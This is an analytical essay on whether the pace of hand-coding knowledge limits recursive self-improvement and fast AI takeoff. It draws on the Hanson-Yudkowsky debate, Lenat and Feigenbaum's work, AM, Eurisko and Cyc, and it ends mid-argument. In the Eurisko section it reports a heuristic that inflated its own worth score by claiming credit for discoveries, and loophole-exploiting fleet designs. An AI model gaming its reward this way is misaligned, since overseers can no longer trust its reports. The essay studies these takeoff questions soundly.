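# Whether the Pace of Hand-Coding Knowledge Limits Recursive Self-Improvement

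## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself, so that one gain can lead to the next. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and its successor would be better still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a smaller example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one and then have a better memory for whatever it tries next.

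In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a very rapid rise). The debate was about takeoff, the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades. It is local if one system or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and widespread if many advance at roughly the same pace.

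The linear-rate argument is an objection to a fast takeoff based on how much a capable mind has to know. A machine might greatly improve its own design and still know very little, and if knowledge accumulates at the same rate every year, a better design won't speed that up. Most of the people who contributed parts of this argument did not accept it as a whole.

### Content, architecture and hand-coding

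The argument depends on a distinction between content and architecture. Content is the facts, rules, concepts, methods and skills a system has, and architecture is the general design by which it stores, uses and acquires them. Mycin, Edward Shortliffe's medical advice program from the 1970s, clearly illustrates both. Its content was a set of medical rules, and its architecture was little more than a loop. The loop started from a possible conclusion, looked for rules that would establish it, then looked for what those rules required, and continued until it reached facts about the patient. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum cite this simplicity as evidence that such programs drew their power from their content.

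In hand-coding, people write knowledge into a system piece by piece in a formal language, which is how Shortliffe's rules got into Mycin. Lenat and Feigenbaum give a sample rule for a program meant to understand language: "If a person gets excited, they break more grammatical rules than usual." A program can't use the English sentence as it stands. Somebody has to choose symbols for a person, excitement and a breach of grammar, and then write the rule in those symbols.

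The largest effort of this sort is Cyc, which Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of the belief that Bob works as an engineer, which Cyc's coders would enter as a relation, "works-as", between two entities, "Bob" and "engineer". Each such statement is called an assertion, and together the assertions form the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, chains assertions into proofs. If the knowledge base also held a rule that engineers earn a salary, the engine could conclude that Bob earns one, even though nobody had entered that fact.

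### The premises

The linear-rate argument then runs as follows.

1. What a system can do depends mainly on its content.
2. Content has to come from outside the system.
3. Content arrives at a roughly constant rate.
4. Better architecture cannot take the place of content.
5. So capability rises slowly, however good the machine becomes at redesigning itself.

Premise 2 supports premise 3, because if a machine could produce its own content, a better machine would presumably produce it faster, and the rate would not stay constant. Premise 4 rules out the other possibility, that the machine could manage with the same knowledge by thinking better.

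Even if all four are granted, the conclusion does not follow, because adding content at a constant rate raises capability at a constant rate only if each new piece adds about the same amount. Lenat and Feigenbaum held instead that, on a difficult task, each added piece improves the program more than the last until the program is competent, and less after that.

### Who holds which part

None of the writers discussed here asserts all five steps. The argument combines steps from their work, and it matters who supplied which, because some of the writers reject the steps they did not supply.

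Premise 1 is Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Knowledge Principle". They hold that a system performs at a high level primarily because of the specific knowledge it can use. Their main example is Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For one compound, with the formula C20H43N, the geometry of possible graphs alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. The rules of chemical valence cut that to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum reduced it to 1,284,792, first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648, and rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data to a single structure. Only one candidate remained, so there was no need for a clever search method. The example is strong support for premise 1 on narrow expert tasks but weaker support for it in general, since human chemists already had the relevant rules and only needed to hand them over.

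Lenat and Feigenbaum also come close to premise 4. Under the heading "Knowledge is All There Is" they conjecture that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated control structure that researchers have yet to discover. Their reason is that strategies for controlling a line of reasoning are themselves knowledge, which a standard program can apply. They therefore count as content much of what Yudkowsky would call architecture. A machine that found a better way to reason would, in their terms, have added to its own content, which would cast doubt on premise 2. Anyone who wants to hold both premises has to draw the line between content and architecture differently, and apply it consistently throughout the argument.

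They assert premise 3 only for hand-coding, where they call the rate "fairly constant". For a machine that already knows a lot, they expect learning by reading and by discovery to speed up as knowledge accumulates, as the learning curves in their paper show. They also don't accept premise 2 as permanent. Their list of knowledge sources includes people and databases, but also nature itself and the system's own knowledge base, from which a program might form new analogies. However, they believe a nearly empty program can't get started by learning, so people must write the first large store of knowledge by hand.

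Yudkowsky's *Complexity and Intelligence* presents an argument for something very like premise 2 in order to answer it. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a thing exactly. Suppose simulated organisms compete in a tournament under fixed rules. However intricate the winner looks, a short program can produce it by running the tournament and selecting the winner. The winner therefore has hardly any more complexity than the tournament's specification. By the same reasoning, a sealed-off AI could never add to its own complexity and would have to get more from outside.

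This is true of Kolmogorov complexity but much less convincing as a claim about capability. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a person who has just read them still can't find it. Working out what is implicit in what you already have can be easy, as it was with Bob's salary, or it can take enormous labour, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure. The argument still supports the narrower point that no amount of thought will supply some facts, such as the result of a coin toss in another room.

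The idea of people adding content to a machine at a steady rate is older than Cyc. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) quotes a 1950 estimate by Alan Turing, who reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write an intelligent program of roughly a billion digits. The linear-rate argument needs this kind of constant-rate calculation, but Turing drew the opposite conclusion from it. He thought "some more expeditious method" desirable, and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Hall estimates that the teaching would take less than 1% of the effort of writing the adult mind directly.

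Hall concludes that takeoff will go more slowly than one might have imagined, but he does not hold the whole chain, because none of his reasons involves content arriving at a constant rate. In 2007 only about the top ten supercomputers could have run a human-level AI. He expected early AIs of that level to be secretaries and truck drivers, not especially good at programming. Engineers need years to turn a theory into working software. He also thought that unlimited self-improvement would have to wait for a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists. Hall describes science and technology as a process that feeds on itself and has grown exponentially.

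Hanson turned premise 1 into an argument about takeoff. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), he expects future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with innovations in architecture as minor additions. This combines premise 1 with computing power and a good part of premise 4. But he does not hold premise 3. He cites Lenat for the lesson that "the more one knows, the faster one can learn", which rules out a constant rate for any system that does its own learning. In the scenario he puts to Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate, AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and how fast they do so depends mainly on how much content there already is, so their growth compounds.

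### Late, slow and non-local

People who invoke the linear-rate argument often have one of three conclusions in mind, and they tend to switch between them. AI might arrive late, meaning that no machine will reach human ability for a long time. Takeoff might be slow, meaning that progress beyond human ability takes years or decades. Or takeoff might be non-local, meaning that no single project gets far ahead of the others. Step 5 of the argument is that takeoff will be slow, and evidence that AI will arrive late or that takeoff will be non-local does little to support it.

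If people have to hand-code a fixed amount of knowledge at a constant rate, dividing the amount by the rate gives the time they need, so a low rate means a late finish. This doesn't determine how fast the machine learns afterwards. It might start reading on the date they finish and get through the world's libraries in a month. Lenat and Feigenbaum, who supplied the constant rate, did not expect AI to be late. They allowed about a decade for hand-coding and another for learning from text, after which they hoped to have a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge.

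They also held that the hand-coding rate drops to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, because beyond it nobody can tell the machine the next fact. A machine could be well ahead of any one person and still be short of that frontier, so hand-coding might set the pace early in a takeoff, but it can't do so once the machine passes the frontier. The linear-rate argument takes a premise about how people give a machine the knowledge they have and applies it to a machine that is surpassing them.

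AI growth can also be non-local without being slow, and Hanson's objection is to locality. In 2011 he opposed the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. He concludes in *Debating Yudkowsky* that one team is quite unlikely to find an architectural innovation that takes it from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. In his 2008 scenario, the AI part of the economy as a whole might grow pretty quickly while no project in it raced ahead of the others.

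In Hanson's model of an economy run by brain emulations (software copies of scanned human brains), output doubles every month to every year, according to Yudkowsky in the debate volume, who gives the present doubling time as sixteen years. At one doubling a month, an economy grows by a factor of 4,096 in a year. The model covers total output and includes no mind smarter than a human, so it does not forecast takeoff as defined above. Still, it makes Hanson an odd person to cite for the view that change will be slow. Yudkowsky made a related point against him, that even if no AI project outruns the rest, the AIs as a group could still leave humans behind.

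A takeoff could also be both slow and local. If hand-coding were the only way to add content, and the company with the largest knowledge base kept it private, that company's lead could widen for thirty years.

Whether the linear-rate argument succeeds comes down to four questions.

- When people hand-code knowledge for decades, does the work really go at a constant rate?
- If content did arrive at a constant rate, would capability have to rise slowly?
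- Can machines gain content that nobody coded, for instance by reading, by experiment or by self-play, in which a system learns from games or tasks it plays against or sets for itself?
- Now that learning from data has largely displaced hand-coding, does some other input that comes only at a human pace, such as human-made tasks or real-world tests, still set the speed?

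## Lenat and Feigenbaum's case that hand-coding runs at a constant rate

Before Cyc, Lenat spent several years on AM and Eurisko, programs that were supposed to need very little hand-coding. Each started with a small stock of knowledge, generated new ideas from it, and made a run of discoveries before stopping. Lenat concluded that the programs had too little knowledge to learn quickly, and that people would have to write in what was missing at whatever speed they could manage. If he was wrong about why the programs stopped, the speed of hand-coding matters much less than he thought.

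### AM and its supply of heuristics

AM (Automated Mathematician) was Lenat's doctoral project, which he finished in 1976. It started with about 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Each concept was a record with labelled slots for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on. AM also kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, ranked by numerical priority. It took the top task and applied whichever heuristics fitted. These filled in slots, created new concepts or added tasks to the list.

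Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces how this procedure led to the prime numbers. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic defined a new concept for the overlap. Some factorisations have exactly two factors, so AM defined the set of factorisations that were pairs and then examined which numbers had such factorisations. This led it to the primes (Lenat supplied the name). Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. Applied to addition and the primes, it led AM to propose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

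AM eventually stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat's explanation was that each interesting discovery had drawn on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic had contributed to about two dozen discoveries. If there are H heuristics and D discoveries, the number of pairings between a heuristic and a discovery it contributed to is both 24 × H and 24 × D, so D equals H. A program with a few hundred heuristics should therefore make a few hundred discoveries and then stop. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, AM made some more discoveries and stopped again.

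This is a linear relation between human input and output, like the later claim about hand-coding. But it is a tally from one program, and it would hold generally only if each new heuristic kept contributing to about two dozen discoveries, however many heuristics there already were.

*EURISKO* (1983) offers a second explanation, which has less to do with how much AM knew. AM stored each definition as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing those programs. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a sensible, more general concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that crude edits often produced something useful, and Lenat admits that, seen this way, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". But the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and crude edits to code that long seldom produce anything useful.

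Haase, who partly reimplemented AM and Eurisko at MIT, gives a third. AM got from sets to numbers using a heuristic called CANONIZE. Given the rule that two lists count as the same if they have the same length, CANONIZE replaced every element of every list with the same token, T. This left one list of Ts for each length, and Lenat labelled these lists "Numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of ways for lists to be alike, and a list of identical Ts had no structure for it to work on again. AM used it only once. Haase argues that a discovery program keeps going only if its outputs can serve as its inputs, and that heuristics like CANONIZE contributed significantly to AM's failure because they broke that cycle. On his account, AM needed a better design at least as much as more knowledge.

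Other researchers could not easily decide between these explanations because Lenat had not published AM's code. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as their example of AI research that produces impressive behaviour by obscure means. They doubted that its control procedure was as simple as Lenat had described. This doubt was serious because Lenat credited the heuristics with the discoveries on the grounds that the rest of the program was nearly trivial. Many of the heuristics were also vague in their published form. Under one of them, a certain kind of conjecture was interesting if it was frequently used, but Lenat gave no threshold for "frequently".

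Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), replied that some of the complaints were misreadings and others were fair. They admitted that the thesis contained real inconsistencies and that the code should have been available. They maintained that the code behind phrases like "not very often" was mostly trivial, and that exceptional cases had been lost in the translation into English. But they reported that, while writing the reply, they had noticed how much mathematical knowledge those small pieces of code contained. If a good deal of AM's heuristic knowledge was in code that nobody had counted as heuristics, then the number of discoveries per listed heuristic is a poor guide to the number of discoveries per unit of knowledge.

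The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich later said that AM succeeded in its behaviour but failed in its methodology, because nobody had run follow-up studies to show why it worked and why it stopped.

### Eurisko

If AM stopped because it couldn't produce new heuristics, the obvious remedy was a program that could. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 and spent about six years getting it to work. At first each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, either of which could be more than a page of Lisp, and edits nearly always ruined them. He gradually split these parts into many small slots, such as one for a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant and another for the concepts it should define. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce usable heuristics.

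Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so it could apply heuristics to heuristics. Lenat gives the example of H12, a heuristic with a long record of success. Another heuristic held that any operator with such a record was worth generalising, so Eurisko made a looser version of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version passed its first relevance test much more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

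This is a small, working example of a program improving its own method of improvement, but it failed in some odd ways. Each heuristic had a worth score of up to 1,000. One of the first that Eurisko synthesised quickly reached 999, and Lenat found that it waited for a valuable conjecture to appear and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. He had to move part of the system into protected code that the heuristics couldn't alter. He had also hoped that Eurisko would rewrite its own control code, but he reports that its attempts always produced bugs.

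Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each entrant in the national tournament had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about fifty parameters, most with around ten possible values, so there were too many designs to search exhaustively. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe weapons, armour, damage and other parts of the game, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the new version and an old one, and turned the differences between winner and loser into candidate design rules. It tested those rules against recorded battles and, if several survived, in new ones.

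One general rule from this was to choose nearly extreme values. The fleet that Lenat entered in July 1981 had 96 ships, 75 of them of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. Most other fleets had about twenty big ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost about fifteen ships and its opponent lost about five, leaving Eurisko with 81 ships against 15. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko produced a very different fleet that won in 1982.

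Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for this and Eurisko about 40%. He looked over the results after every twelve hours or so of computing, threw out heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He contributed judgement about which of the program's ideas were worth pursuing, and Eurisko had no good substitute for that. None of his share came from skill at the game, which he told the journalist George Johnson he had never played by hand.

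Most of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because it worked from few assumptions about what a fleet should look like.

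That's a surprising view from someone who was about to devote his career to giving machines common sense. The two views are compatible, though, because Lenat had built so much knowledge into the simulator. Everything that decided a Traveller battle was in the rules, and Eurisko could answer any question about a design by running the battle. In most subjects no such simulator exists, and where one does, it limits what a program can find. Lenat's example is that a program experimenting on a simulation of Newtonian mechanics might discover Newton's laws but will never discover Einstein's.

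Eurisko's results outside Traveller were mixed. In three-dimensional chip design, it ran for about ten times as long as it had on Traveller. Roughly one candidate device in 500 was interesting, and Lenat considered the work quite successful. In set theory and number theory, it ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that he agreed were interesting. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, but he conceded that none was a powerful heuristic specific to either field.

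Heuristics for finding heuristics let Eurisko get further than AM, but it also stopped making progress. Lenat had supplied a fixed stock of them, and each stopped being useful after perhaps a dozen uses, much as AM's heuristics had.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the slow work of extracting knowledge from human experts as a bottleneck that discovery programs might eventually get around. Four years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum had given up on discovery as the way to start. They write that they had expected Eurisko to run short of computing time, and had hoped its limit would be the need to learn new representations, but it instead lacked a massive share of the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. They compare Eurisko and its predecessor, AM, to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees.

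Lenat and Feigenbaum describe the programs' methods as "probably adequate". Their diagnosis depends on this, since more knowledge would not have helped if the methods were inadequate. But they report no test of the same methods with a much larger knowledge base, the experiment that would distinguish their diagnosis from Haase's.

### How performance depends on knowledge

The 1987 paper gives the general theory behind this diagnosis. Learning is a task like any other, so the Knowledge Principle applies to it, and a program that knows little will learn slowly. Lenat and Feigenbaum call this a Catch 22.

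Lenat and Feigenbaum also sketch a curve of a program's performance on a task against the amount of knowledge it contains. Below a certain minimum, the program can't state the problem properly. Above that minimum, returns rise and difficult tasks "succumb nonlinearly to knowledge" until the program is as competent as an ordinary practitioner. The curve then flattens because further pieces of knowledge deal with rarer and rarer cases, and it flattens again once the program contains everything that experts know to be relevant. They estimate that for many narrow practical tasks, between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules are enough to make a program competent, and as many again bring it close to expertise.

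The last set of rules that chemists added to Dendral cut the number of candidates by a much larger factor than any other set. This may not support the claim, though, because those rules might have been just as powerful if the chemists had added them first.

A few people can write a thousand rules in a year or two, and by 1987 companies had many profitable expert systems of about that size. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a much larger effort was necessary because these systems failed in situations their builders had not anticipated. A program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through the hole. A program for scheduling the factory's machines cannot work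 this out if its builders described the machine at only one level of detail.

Lenat and Feigenbaum generalise from such cases to the Breadth Hypothesis, which is that a system can behave intelligently in unexpected situations only if it can fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit might try a general remedy, such as hitting it, or think of it as plumbing and look for leaks. Both abilities need very large and varied knowledge, most of which nobody writes down because everyone has it.

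Reading also requires this common-sense knowledge. "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen" refer to different sorts of pen, and the grammar doesn't show which. A reader has to know how big boxes are and where people keep ink. People write for readers who already have common sense, so Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect a program to pick it up by reading, at least at first. They were less sure of the Breadth Hypothesis than of the Knowledge Principle, and said they would have called it a principle too if they had equally hard evidence for it.

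### Three ways to learn, and how fast each one goes

The constant rate appears in one figure and a few paragraphs of explanation. The figure's three curves plot how fast a system can learn more against how much it already knows.

The curve for learning by discovery is almost flat at the left, where Lenat and Feigenbaum place AM, Eurisko and every other program of the time. It gets steadily steeper because the more a system knows, the faster it can discover more. Learning from language doesn't work until a system has a certain amount of knowledge. Once the system is fluent, it can learn faster by asking people or reading what they wrote than by rediscovering it all, until it reaches the frontier of human knowledge.

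Unlike the other methods, hand-coding runs at a "fairly constant" rate, probably because the coder does the understanding. A person does most of the work of figuring out what a sentence takes for granted and writing it in a formal language, and a machine that knows more doesn't save them much of it. This is an advantage at the left of the figure, because hand-coding works on a machine that knows nothing, but it becomes a handicap further to the right.

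Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a larger knowledge base would slow hand-coding somewhat in one way and speed it up in another. Before adding something, a coder has to find the concepts related to it, which takes longer in a larger base. They suggest that the time might grow as the logarithm of the base's size. If so, a hundredfold increase, from ten thousand entries to a million, would make each search only 50% longer. But coders seldom start from a blank record. They copy an existing entry for something similar and change only what differs, and a larger base is more likely to contain a close match.

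Lenat and Feigenbaum don't claim to know which of these effects is stronger, and say that only trying to build such a knowledge base will show it. They also give no measurements of coding speed. The linear-rate argument therefore rests on a premise that, in 1987, was a guess that two opposing effects would be small or would roughly cancel, and they presented it as something to test.

They also note that the curves can be turned into a forecast of how much a system knows over time. They give no equations, but the idea is easy to write down. Let K be the amount the system knows, h the rate of hand-coding, L(K) the rate of learning from language and D(K) the rate of discovery. If all three go on at once, then

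dK/dt = h + L(K) + D(K).

While K is small, L and D are close to zero, and K grows linearly at rate h. At the crossover, the system's own learning becomes faster than h. After that, the growth rate depends mostly on K, and K grows faster as it gets larger. If L were simply proportional to K, growth would be close to exponential, but Lenat and Feigenbaum don't commit to a formula. At the frontier, both h and L fall to zero, leaving only D(K).

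So for these authors the constant rate limits the run-up to the crossover, and not what follows it.

Their remarks about the far side of the frontier are more useful to a defender of slow takeoff, though they have nothing to do with hand-coding. They leave open whether the discovery curve will slope up or down there. Elsewhere in the paper, arguing against the enthusiasm for highly parallel computers, they observe that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second. Each experiment takes months or years, only a moderate number are worth doing at any one time, and the results determine what to try next. These constraints would slow a machine that relied on such experiments, however much it knew.

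### A million frames in ten years

The figure led to a three-stage programme. People would first hand-code a large, broad knowledge base. Once it was big enough, the system would learn faster by reading and by absorbing databases. To go beyond what humans know, it would then have to do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the whole programme to occupy AI for about three decades, and insisted that it would not take three centuries.

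The timetable depended on how much knowledge there was to code. Lenat and Feigenbaum measured this in frames, each a record of the system's knowledge about one concept. They expected significant benefits from fewer than a million frames, and cited three estimates of how many would be needed to match the full breadth of human knowledge.

- The Cyc project multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames per article, which makes 900,000.
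- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, supposed that people store about four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allow for growing up, that makes 800,000.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimates count different things (pieces of articles, words, memories) and each depends on a multiplier that somebody chose. Lenat and Feigenbaum mention two other approaches that give far larger numbers: counting the brain's connections and counting the picture elements in mental images. They set these aside because nobody knew how connections store memories, or whether mental images are as detailed as they seem.

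Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and one decade for the million frames. That works out at twenty people coding full time, each adding 5,000 frames a year, at a cost of $50 a frame. Over a 2,000-hour working year, each coder would add two and a half frames an hour. By Minsky's estimate, a child exceeds that rate around the clock.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought the hand-coding might not need to be finished. An analogy works only if the listener knows the thing being compared to. If good analogies were spread evenly over everything people know, a system with 30% of that knowledge would follow about 30% of them, and they judged that between 20% and 50% would be enough. They acknowledge that they had no data on whether good analogies are spread evenly.

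Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking mainly for what the writer had assumed any reader would know, more than for the facts it stated. For example, if a sentence mentions that people use up coke in turning ore into metal, a reader can infer that the metal is worth more than the coke or the ore. The coders would write that down, then the more general rule that the products of a commercial process are worth more than what went into it. They also filled in what must have happened between sentences, and asked what questions a reader of the article should be able to answer.

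Only a person who already understands the text can do any of this work, which is the best reason to expect it to proceed at a human pace. But Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to help eventually, by proposing analogies and pointing out gaps, so even the hand-coding stage was not expected to stay entirely manual.

Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming and the evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis strong. They claimed only a moderate basis for the three-stage programme, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete it before 2000. Cyc missed that date by a wide margin.

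### Smith's reply

In 1991 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a longer version of the paper along with a reply by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, "The owl and the electric encyclopedia". Smith objects that Lenat and Feigenbaum go straight from a broad intuition, that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge, to a detailed plan for typing it in, without the theory that ought to connect the two. He asks, for instance, whether the meaning of a statement in the knowledge base depends on the context and on what the system does with it, and whether explicit statements can capture everything people know. He also asks whether a system can really know about the world if it takes no part in it.

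These questions matter because the constant rate is measured in frames per year, and anyone who uses it to predict capability has to assume that frames are a reasonable measure of knowledge. If Smith's doubts are justified, a team could add frames for a decade at the steady pace the linear-rate argument predicts while the machine's understanding hardly improved.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had already given a general answer to objections of principle in 1987, writing that they regarded such limitations as engineering problems. They thought AI had plenty of theories about how intelligence works, and that finding out what a very large knowledge base could do required building one.

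## Hanson's case that knowledge, not design, sets the pace

Lenat offered his diagnosis of AM and Eurisko as advice to people building AI, and Hanson turned it into an objection to a local takeoff. If a program's abilities come mostly from the knowledge it contains, a clever new design does not give a team much advantage over its rivals. Part of Hanson's case rests on his own experience of AI research. His university profile, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

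### Insights that would fit on a page

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing about this on the Extropians email list in September 1998. In *Re*, Yudkowsky (1998) quotes Hanson's side to answer it.

Hanson concluded that AI depends on a great many little insights, because people need years of reading and experience to become good at it. If most progress had come from half a dozen big insights, he wrote, somebody could write them all on one short page, and anyone who read and understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

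Hanson's view is hard to dispute as a description of what a newcomer has to learn, but it is weaker evidence of what a new discovery could add. Yudkowsky replied that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences and takes years to understand. Hanson could answer that those years go into learning smaller things. But plenty of physicists in 1915 had already learned the smaller things, and Einstein's idea still made a large difference to them. A field can require everyone in it to learn a great deal of detail and still advance a long way because of one idea.

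Hanson made two further points in 1998 that he has repeated ever since. The first was that Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but ignored the lesson Lenat drew from it, which Hanson took to be that people had already found most of the big insights. The second was that if there were sudden breakthroughs in human evolution, they raised the rate at which the human population could grow but did not make it jump in size. The number of Cro-Magnons, he argued, did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. He thought history gave some reason to expect faster growth in future, but very little reason to expect "AI gods in a few weeks".

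Hanson also denied that self-improvement would be new. Yudkowsky had said nothing in nature enhances its own intelligence as an AI would. Hanson answered that cultures do something similar, because adults can change what they teach the young. On this view, recursive self-improvement has been going on for thousands of years and has produced mostly steady growth.

### What Hanson took from Cyc

In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky again praised Eurisko, but said Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson found this combination odd, and replied in December that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best self-improving AI so far should seriously consider what Lenat thinks he learned from it. Hanson summed up the lesson as "architecture is overrated". If that is right, he said, takeoffs driven by better architecture become less plausible. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on Lenat's diagnosis,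 which Haase disputed.

Hanson did not defend every choice Lenat had made. He listed the usual complaints that Cyc's statements look too much like logic, that its coders began from things like encyclopedia articles, that it answers questions but does not act, and that its owners keep most of it private. He still thought its size, scope and integration were spectacular, and he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge and translate it into their own formats. He also expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing, but language models later learned from ordinary writing without using Cyc.

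He also noted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense, and took this as a reason not to expect human-level AI soon. This is an argument for AI arriving late rather than for a slow takeoff.

At the end of the 2008 exchange, Hanson tried to work out how much new architecture a local takeoff would need. He imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, just enough for the system to find the next one. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2^20, or just over a million. Hanson considered this "nowhere near enough" for one project to go from unnoticed to ruling the world.

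Whether Hanson is right depends on what he means by "effective", which he does not say. If he means output per person, a team of ten would do the work of about ten million people, which is well under 1% of the world's population, and his judgement looks reasonable. If he means the quality of the system's thinking, there is no obvious way to convert it into a number of ordinary people, because a large number of less capable minds can't always do what one more capable mind can.

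### Five reasons to think powerful insights are rare

By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are, meaning how much each one achieves alone. *Debating Yudkowsky* sets out the scenario he rejects. A team finds a powerful insight about thinking in general and builds an AI that embodies it. This AI finds further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined, and rebuilds itself around each one. Eventually it learns so well that within a few weeks it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world put together.

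Hanson sets aside the advantages of fast chips and editable code, since every competing team would have them. He then gives five reasons to think that sufficiently powerful insights are quite rare.

Hanson starts from research in economics and technology which finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations. Widely useful ones are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically all mental tasks, so an insight that improved all of it would have about the widest scope an innovation can have. This is probably his best reason, because the evidence comes from many industries. But that evidence is about where value usually comes from, and a local takeoff needs only a few exceptions.

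Hanson had already given a detailed example in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate volume. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. The tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools, though it had seemed the best candidate for a small group that could take off this way. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have changed much. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

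The Engelbart example is strong evidence against the view that a self-improving loop is enough. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who attributed Engelbart's failure to how little the team's output improved its own abilities, since better software left the programmers with the same brains.

Hanson next expands his historical point from 1998. Whatever first set humans apart sped up growth in the population they could support, as farming and industry later did, but it gave no immediate increase. All three seem to have provided better ways of spreading innovations, so he infers that any improvement in the architecture of the human brain must mainly have helped people spread ideas. He credits the human advantage over chimpanzees to culture, which language made more precise and free hands made more useful. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, which would explain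 why a small biological difference had such large effects.

This account supports the view that content matters more than architecture, but it fits poorly with the claim that takeoffs are non-local. Hanson himself points out that the groups who came second to farming and industry still made big gains, whereas chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them well enough to benefit. So in one of his three historical cases, the first movers took nearly all the gains, and they did it by accumulating content.

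He then cites the lore among older AI researchers that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. In 2008 he had reported the same impression from his own reading of the field, writing that researchers endlessly recombined a few old concepts and worked too much on architecture in systems "starved for content". This is weak evidence, because none of these researchers had seen a general AI built and so could not know which rearrangements would matter, and a new arrangement of familiar parts can work far better than earlier ones.

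Hanson's fourth reason returns to Eurisko, and here he admits that Cyc had a great deal of content by 2011 and still did not learn fast. He suggests that it might not have enough yet, "or perhaps Lenat sought the wrong content or format". Each of these is possible, but together they make the theory difficult to refute, since some shortage or mistake in the content can explain any failure. The suggestion about format also weakens his case, because how a system stores what it knows is part of its architecture, as this debate normally uses the word. If Cyc's format was the problem, it needed a better design.

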